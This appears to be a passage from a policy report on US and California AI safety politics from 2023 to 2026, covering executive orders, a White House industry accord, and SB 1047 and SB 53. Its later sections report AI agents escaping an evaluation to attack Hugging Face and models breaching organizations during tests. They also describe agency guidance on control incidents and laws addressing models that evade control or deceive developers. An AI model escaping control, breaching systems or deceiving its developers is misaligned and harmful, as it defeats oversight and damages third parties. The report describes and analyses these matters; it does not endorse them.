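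Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a license to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. That September, at least two fellows attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to journalists and the public.

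Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million that spring to RAND, a think tank that advises the government, for research on AI and biological risks. In April Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the draft was not final. The request still resembles what Schattschneider expected from a side that is doing well in a small dispute.

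The advocates were much more open about the danger itself. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another group funded by Open Philanthropy, organized a one-sentence public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of researchers and executives signed. That year the advocates publicized the danger while discussing the remedy in private, and they do not seem to have lost any meetings because of the publicity.

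Politico reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI risks very seriously, largely dominated the British government's work on advanced AI. In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test models. Several leading developers made a voluntary agreement to let governments test new models before release.

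Kamala Harris, then vice president, represented the United States. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) recalled using the occasion to describe a future in which AI advances the public interest. In her London speech that week, she argued that when an older person loses health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, the threat to that person is existential. Safety advocates had helped put AI risk on the agenda, but they did not control which harms would count as AI risks.

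Their most concrete American result came two days before the summit. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers to tell the government about a model's training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what its safety tests had found. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data came mainly from biological sequences.

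The order set a precise threshold but had modest consequences. It required developers to submit the results of their own tests, but it gave officials no power to stop a release if the results were alarming. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* first said that the government would run independent tests, and now carries a correction. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it.

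### The charge that the network served the industry

Some critics of this network were AI researchers who also wanted regulation. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. She also thought a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on the company's board.

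Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest when congressional fellows worked on issues in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation had no active role in choosing or placing fellows. He argued that rules for the largest models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller rivals, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document slightly weakens that reply. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued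 ideological diversity.

Levine's argument about costs holds for a start-up that never intends to build a very large model, but not for one that wants to catch up with OpenAI and would then need a license. However, the companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to require licenses, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners." If the network was working for the industry, it is unclear which company's policy it was supposed to promote.

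Congress did not pass a licensing law, so the critics probably overestimated how much a fellow in a senator's office could achieve. Their complaint about disclosure has held up better. An adviser with unclear funding becomes a liability when someone else explains that funding to the public, and opponents with very different politics later made the same accusation of industry capture.

### The loss of access in 2025

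Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, 448 days after it was signed. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety," according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to evaluate models.

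The attacks became personal in October. After Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. The same month, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas his company had sent to small advocacy groups, including Encode, which had supported a safety law in California. Kwon questioned who was funding OpenAI's critics and whether they were acting with Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

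The election best explains when the advocates lost their access. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so before his officials could have had much experience with any particular safety group.

Industry influence helps explain who took the advocates' place. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's other main adviser on AI, were experts in technology investing, not in the technical evaluation of models. The industry's lobbying is hard to separate from the election, since technology investors had supported Trump's campaign partly in the expectation of a different AI policy.

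The advocates' own publicity is a weaker explanation. Sacks and Kwon made their accusations nine months after the revocation, so the accusations cannot have caused it. The two men were largely reacting to the advocates' work on state laws, which Trump tried to restrain with another order in December 2025. Publicity may have made officials more hostile, but the advocates had already lost access to the White House.

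Britain is a rough comparison. It also changed governments, in July 2024, and also renamed its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, but the institute continued to test models before release. A new government does not have to end this kind of access, and some of the testing staff in the United States remained too. The Associated Press reports that the American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The advocates lost most of their influence over the president's advisers, which is a narrower loss than is usually described.

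### Mythos and the 30-day order

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software with unusual speed, and withheld it from the public. The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," effectively blacklisting it. According to Axios, the White House was soon preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway, and was considering an executive order under which the government would vet new models before release.

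Axios pointed out that many of these ideas had been in Biden's order. The people who had promoted them in 2023 were now less visible, and the argument for testing returned to the White House mainly through security officials and the industry. The White House cyber office held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups, and officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the planned order. Sources at the companies said their firms were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

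Trump rejected a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it on May 21. It would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 90 days before other outside partners received it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On June 2 Trump privately signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

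*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the order's procedure for early access. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model." If it is, the developer may give the government early access, after which the model goes to "trusted partners" that the government and the developer have chosen together. A company that declines faces no penalty but may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts. The order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing.

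Accounts differ on how much the industry won. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*) that Sacks had secured the 30-day window and the voluntary form, and had pushed for the clause ruling out licensing. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, from Tech Policy Press, points out that the May draft was also voluntary and ruled out licensing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Sacks may have won these points in earlier negotiations, but the main change between May 21 and June 2 was that he cut the window by 60 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order" and lost the war.

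The June order is in one respect more technically precise than Biden's, because it tests a model's hacking ability directly. Biden's order used a compute threshold, which is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one. However, the June test covers only hacking, so it would not detect a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or one that tended to evade its developer's control. The test is also classified, so researchers without a security clearance, including most independent safety experts, cannot check whether its threshold is sensible.

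The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the testing framework, but it did not release the document or disclose what measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so safety advocates who had asked for government testing could not tell how much of it they had got.

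### Rogue agents and calls for a slower pace

By then the public had a more vivid reason to worry than a model most people could not use. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

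The White House finalized its framework a few weeks after these breaches (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The June order had already set the deadline, so the breaches did not cause the framework. They had more effect on what the companies and their employees were willing to say.

Employees called for a slower pace in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier." In early September an Anthropic employee resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

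The calls were harder to dismiss than a letter from an advocacy group because they came from people with access to both the technology and the government. They also resembled the doubts of government scientists that had helped opponents in the nuclear cooling dispute. But a chief executive who asks for coordination is also asking his competitors to slow down with him, and coordination on pace can protect the companies already ahead.

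### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Musk for xAI. Trump has ordered federal officials to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

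Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that they do not break into computer systems. An internal team is to check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently, and a committee of independent board members is to receive the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

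The accord has a clear counterpart to Amodei's outside evaluators but none to his proposal to coordinate the pace of development. That omission may be why all six could sign. Zuckerberg, who had suggested two weeks earlier that the industry did not need to slow down, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. Culpepper's research suggests that business has more influence when companies agree. The accord let them agree on audits without settling their dispute about speed.

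The accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order but gives the government a smaller role. The June procedure remained available for hacking risks, but for biological weapons or loss of control, the companies would choose and pay their own auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the White House as moving toward lighter regulation while calls for regulation were growing.

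### What moved the White House

The shock of Mythos's capabilities was the main cause of the policy change in the spring. Officials with no sympathy for safety advocates changed their position after the model's release and wrote an order about the one danger it had demonstrated. If pressure from voters had been the main cause, the order would probably have covered jobs or children as well. But one of Axios's sources said that work on a testing framework had begun before the release, so Mythos seems to have strengthened the position of security officials who already wanted one.

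Company insiders influenced how the government acted on its alarm. Anthropic made Mythos a political event by announcing what the model could do and refusing to release it. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, helped shorten the access period. In September the executives accepted outside auditors. Amodei had just endorsed that idea in an essay, but this does not prove that the essay led to its adoption.

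Public pressure is the hardest factor to measure. The Associated Press mentions growing public anxiety about AI agents and places Trump's policy changes after the Anthropic resignation, but that sequence doesn't show that public pressure caused the changes. The way he presented the two measures is a better clue. He signed the June order in private, but he signed the September accord with six famous executives and then posted it on his social media site. The ceremony makes more sense if he wanted to reassure voters. If so, public concern influenced when and how visibly the government acted, while the companies had more influence over the terms.

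### Changes since October

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. That could help safety advocates regain access to government. The force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so it is too early to know whether being consulted will give advocates any influence.

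Civil servants wrote the most technically careful document of the period. On October 16 the NSA and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that go wrong during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, the agencies do not count that as primarily a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent to do it.

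This definition closely matches what safety advocates mean by loss of control. The agencies also tell developers to expect AI agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and to resume work only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices partly carry out a recommendation in the administration's July 2025 AI plan. Some of the insiders' agenda therefore survived among technical staff during the year when the White House seemed most hostile to it.

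The Associated Press reported in November that the renamed testing center, which helped write the practices, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and was informally reporting to a White House office. It also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some people thought being closer to the president might bring it money and attention, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry. Outsiders will find it difficult to tell who was right unless the center resumes publishing.

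On December 3 the administration and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American news site Semafor, says the companies have yet to define fully the "critical areas" they will monitor. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This gives the companies a large part in deciding what counts as passing an audit.

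### How long insider gains last

| Measure | When it applies | What developers do | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Training compute above a fixed threshold | Report on training, security and their own safety tests | Binding | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | A classified test finds advanced hacking ability | May give the government access for up to 30 days | Voluntary | In force |
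| White House accord, September 2026 | A company has signed | Monitor models, hire outside auditors and report to a board committee | Voluntary | First deadlines fall on December 31 |

Biden's order was the only one of the three that bound developers. Insiders could obtain it quickly because it needed no vote in Congress, and for the same reason one signature was enough to revoke it. A few experts also produced the nuclear cooling rule of 1973, but a permanent agency with legal authority over reactors adopted it, and it lasted for decades.

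Government institutions for testing AI have lasted longer than the duties placed on developers. The American testing center is on its third name and has lost much of its independence, but it still employs people who can evaluate a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a similar point about the June order, which is formally voluntary but creates classified benchmarks and a government-run review process. A later president who wanted mandatory testing could build on these institutions, but would probably need Congress to authorize the requirement.

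The accord has fewer means of enforcement. Its signers conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal. Until a legislature does so, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can replace the auditor or leave the accord.

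## California's SB 1047 and the narrower law that followed

A state law would have been harder to undo than Biden's executive order. On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

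### What the bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of over $10 million. The most advanced models of the time had been trained with roughly a tenth as many operations as the main threshold, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee knew of no existing model that the bill would cover.

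The duties concerned "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

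Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

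The bill required developers to take reasonable care, and the attorney general could sue those who didn't. A violation that caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or an injunction before anyone was harmed.

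### Changes between February and August

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models above the compute threshold and any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, regardless of cost. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, which the bill called a "positive safety determination." Before training a model, the developer had to consider whether it could make this determination.

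The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, claiming that a developer could not train a model until it had made the determination, and could not make the determination without training and testing the model. But the bill let a developer train a model without the determination, as long as it adopted the bill's safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. Even so, the Assembly committee also found it confusing to require a determination about a model that did not yet exist. In June it removed the exemption, which had by then been renamed, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks.

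The same committee fixed the definition of harm, which had counted only harms that would have been much harder to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that the earlier text might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have used a knife instead.

Wiener made his largest concessions on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed them in the group's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false certificates and limited most fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. He also dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its most important tasks to an existing agency. Without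 the division to receive their safety protocols, developers would have to publish them, with redactions, and send them to the attorney general.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought these changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass. The changes weakened enforcement much more than the technical duties. The February text called for outside audits only "as appropriate," the June amendments made them compulsory from 2028, and the final version moved the date up to 2026. The testing and shutdown requirements and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases all survived the Legislature.

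### How the fight grew

The dispute was small in its early months, and the advocates were winning. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed 41 supporting organizations, many of them AI safety groups and small technology firms, and nine opponents, nearly all trade associations. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

By the Assembly committee's hearing in June, the number of registered opponents had risen to 19 and the number of supporters had fallen to 39, not counting four groups that wanted amendments. The new opponents included associations of land title companies, fuel retailers and traffic-barricade firms, few of whose members were likely to train a frontier model. Opposition had spread through organized business in the way Schattschneider warned about.

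The fight over the bill widened quickly over the summer. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk and the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while dozens of academics signed a letter against it. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill as it then stood. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed it.

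People from film and television were the last to join the dispute. In September more than 100 of them, including Jane Fonda and the director J. J. Abrams, asked Newsom to sign the bill. National media covered the dispute as a contest between Hollywood and Silicon Valley, a framing that had little to do with the bill's audits or compute thresholds.

The companies and investors did most to widen the fight, after the bill had passed the Senate almost unopposed. Schattschneider's advice to the losing side therefore fits them better than it fits the advocates. The final Senate vote was 29 to 9, with eight more senators voting no than in May, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The office reported an Assembly vote of 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), though Ghaffary (2024) had reported 41 to 9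 on the day of the vote. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Even on the office's count, the bill was five Assembly votes short of that.

### Prison, startups and open models

SB 1047's penalties for unsafe conduct were civil in every version, but earlier versions also exposed developers to criminal liability for perjury. The February text required a developer that claimed its model was safe enough to be exempt to certify this under penalty of perjury. A summer version, as summarized by Plural Policy, extended the penalty to certificates of compliance in general. The Chamber of Commerce was therefore right in June to mention "potential criminal liability." But perjury requires knowingly lying, so a developer that made an honest mistake about its model would not have committed it. Platformer reported that AI companies had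 warned loudly about startup founders being thrown in jail. That warning was misleading before August 15, and afterward the bill created no criminal liability, although older laws against filing false documents with the state still applied.

The warning about startups was more reasonable at first. Under the February definition, a small company that found a cheap way to match the best models of 2024 might have had to meet all the bill's duties. By June the bill had its $100 million minimum, which only the Legislature could change, and from August nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning counted as a developer. An ordinary startup would therefore have had no duties. It might still have suffered indirectly if, say, a large developer became less willing to release models for others to build on. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench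 the largest developers, but that is a prediction about the market and cannot be checked against the bill's text.

The third warning was that the bill would end open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run or alter a copy. The February text gave real cause for concern because it required a developer without a safety determination to be able to shut down a model, including all copies on computers held by "a person," without saying which person. A developer cannot switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded. The June amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, and the committee assured open-source programmers that their downloads would not contain a kill switch.

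The harder problem was that developers still had to consider what other people might do to a model after its release. The committee cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million used in the original training. A user could remove an open model's safeguards with very little additional training, and the developer might have to answer for the result. The final text was also unclear about the developer's responsibility, because its definition of a derivative could be read to exclude copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. SB 1047 would not have applied to the great majority of open models, which were far too small, but it would have made publishing the weights of a very large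 one legally risky.

### What supporters claimed

Supporters also made some doubtful claims. In April, Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the vast majority of AI startups would have "zero new duties" because only models costing over $100 million were large enough to be covered. That was a fair description of prices in 2024, but the version before the committee did not mention $100 million, and it also covered cheaper models with similar performance. His claim was well supported only once the bill included the minimum cost.

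The Assembly committee denied that the bill created a state-run licensing system. But its amendments, set out in the same analysis, would have barred developers, starting on January 1, 2028, from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. Companies would find that requirement hard to distinguish from a license. The denial was true of the final version, which required yearly audits but no approval before release.

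Wiener's office called the finished bill "light touch." That is fair about the number of companies covered, since only a handful could afford to train a covered model, though opponents exaggerated who would be subject to the bill. The Assembly committee also noted that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. The phrase is harder to apply to the bill's effect on covered developers, which supporters tended to understate, because the bill could forbid a release and fine a developer tens of millions of dollars.

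### Polls with opposite results

Both sides also had polls. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, found that 59 percent of Californians supported SB 1047 in July 2024 and 70 percent in late August. Its August question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. A national YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, an affiliate of one of the bill's sponsors, put support at 78 percent. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

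The Chamber's question described a new state agency, potential fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups that did not carry out bureaucrats' orders, and companies leaving California. Under the final bill, a startup could owe such a fine only after spending more than $100 million on computing power. The institute's wording was closer to the bill's text, but it left out the cost of compliance and the ban on some releases, and few people object to appropriate precautions against a catastrophe.

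Support therefore ranged from 28 to 78 percent. Some of that gap may come from polling different populations, but settled public opinion of SB 1047 would not have shifted so much with the wording. The favorable polls show that Californians liked the general idea of safety testing when pollsters described it. They are weak evidence of how much voters cared, because a person who answers "support" may never have heard of the bill before or think about it again. Newsom had no strong reason to expect that voters would punish him for a veto.

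### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected most specifically to the threshold. He thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

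These objections would change the bill in different ways. If small models can be dangerous, it should cover more of them, but if a large model's harmless uses deserve lighter treatment, it should demand less. Senator Scott Wiener's office made a similar complaint on the day of the veto. Someone could hold both views and want a law based on risk instead of size, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can draft a recipe and help plan a cyberattack, and its developer has to decide on safeguards before knowing which task a customer will request.

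Newsom's criticism about small models was factually correct. The agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum cost, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. The February version would have covered at least some such models through its test of similar performance, but that test was gone by the summer. The minimum cost became the standard answer to fears that the bill would hurt startups, but it also exposed the bill to Newsom's criticism.

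Newsom remained open to state regulation. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted." He also credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI.

### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a panel of experts, which California Compute says would give the Legislature a science-based analysis of AI risk. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticized SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

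The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. It did not endorse a bill, but it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders be able to assess models, the law protect whistleblowers, and the state collect incident reports. It considered compute a useful threshold but thought most rules should combine it with other measures. The group, whose leaders included a prominent critic of SB 1047, had therefore endorsed much of the advocates' program, but not the ban on dangerous releases.

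Wiener had introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report, he added disclosure requirements. That version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill in September. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other large developers opposed it much less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

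| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
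| Testing | Assess the model before release and keep results that others can replicate | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize risk assessments for each new model |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
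| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, or 30 percent for a repeat, mostly after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone is harmed |

Both bills included protections for employees who report dangers. SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and SB 53 has no such rule.

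The two measures differ most in who sets the standard. Under SB 1047, a court could have judged whether a developer took reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of its competitors. SB 53 makes a large developer keep the promises in its own published framework, so a company with a vague framework has little to violate. SB 53's fines are also small for large developers. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power could have owed $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047, but would owe at most $1 million under SB 53.

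The later law is better in some respects, however. The attorney general can fine a developer for a false statement or a missing report without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also describes loss of control more precisely. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and reportable incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Large developers also have to send summaries to the state covering the risks from models they use only internally, which can be more capable than the ones they sell.

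### Whether the fight helped

The public conflict may have killed the stronger bill. Senate votes against it rose from one to nine as public attention grew, which gives this view some support. Opposition from prominent Democrats in Congress also made it easier for Newsom, a Democrat, to veto a bill his own party had passed. He wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Few of them had attracted comparable attention, but they were also narrower and threatened the large developers less.

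The weakness of this reading is that the companies did not need publicity to reach the governor. Google, Meta and the Chamber of Commerce could have asked for a veto in private, and Culpepper's research suggests that business does best when it lobbies privately. The dispute could stay small only while the bill was far from becoming law, because any bill that could have stopped the release of a product worth billions would have attracted the industry's full attention by the time it reached Newsom's desk.

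On the other reading, the fight over SB 1047 created the pressure that made SB 53 possible. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed something similar on the day of the veto. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), their joint statement, credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. The sponsors had an obvious motive to say this after losing, so a statement from the other side is more persuasive. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) thanked Newsom for the veto and in the same statement said it expected more work on new standards in 2025.

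If the size threshold had been the decisive reason for Newsom's veto of SB 1047, he should have objected to SB 53 as well. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, adds a test of company revenue, and does no more than SB 1047 to address small, specialized models. But it drops the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown duty, the audits and the large penalties, which were the most costly parts for developers. This suggests that industry opposition to those duties mattered more than the objection Newsom stressed, though it does not show that the opposition had to be public to succeed.

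The texts also favor the second reading. The duty to publish a safety protocol entered SB 1047 only in the August amendments, when Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division in response to criticism. A similar duty became the center of SB 53. The conflict therefore helped shape the later law as well as put it on the agenda.

Other factors also helped SB 53 pass. Several leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law would require little more of them. Models had also improved, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help someone make a biological weapon. These changes explain why the companies could accept a disclosure law, but not why California enacted one when Congress and nearly every other state did not. The main exception is New York, which passed the RAISE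 Act.

Records from the governor's office would be the best further evidence. If Newsom's staff were already planning an expert panel and a milder bill in the spring of 2024, the summer's publicity did little to produce them. If the plan dates from September, it was probably a response to the fight. On the public evidence, the conflict probably helped SB 53 pass, though Newsom might well have vetoed the stronger SB 1047 even without it.

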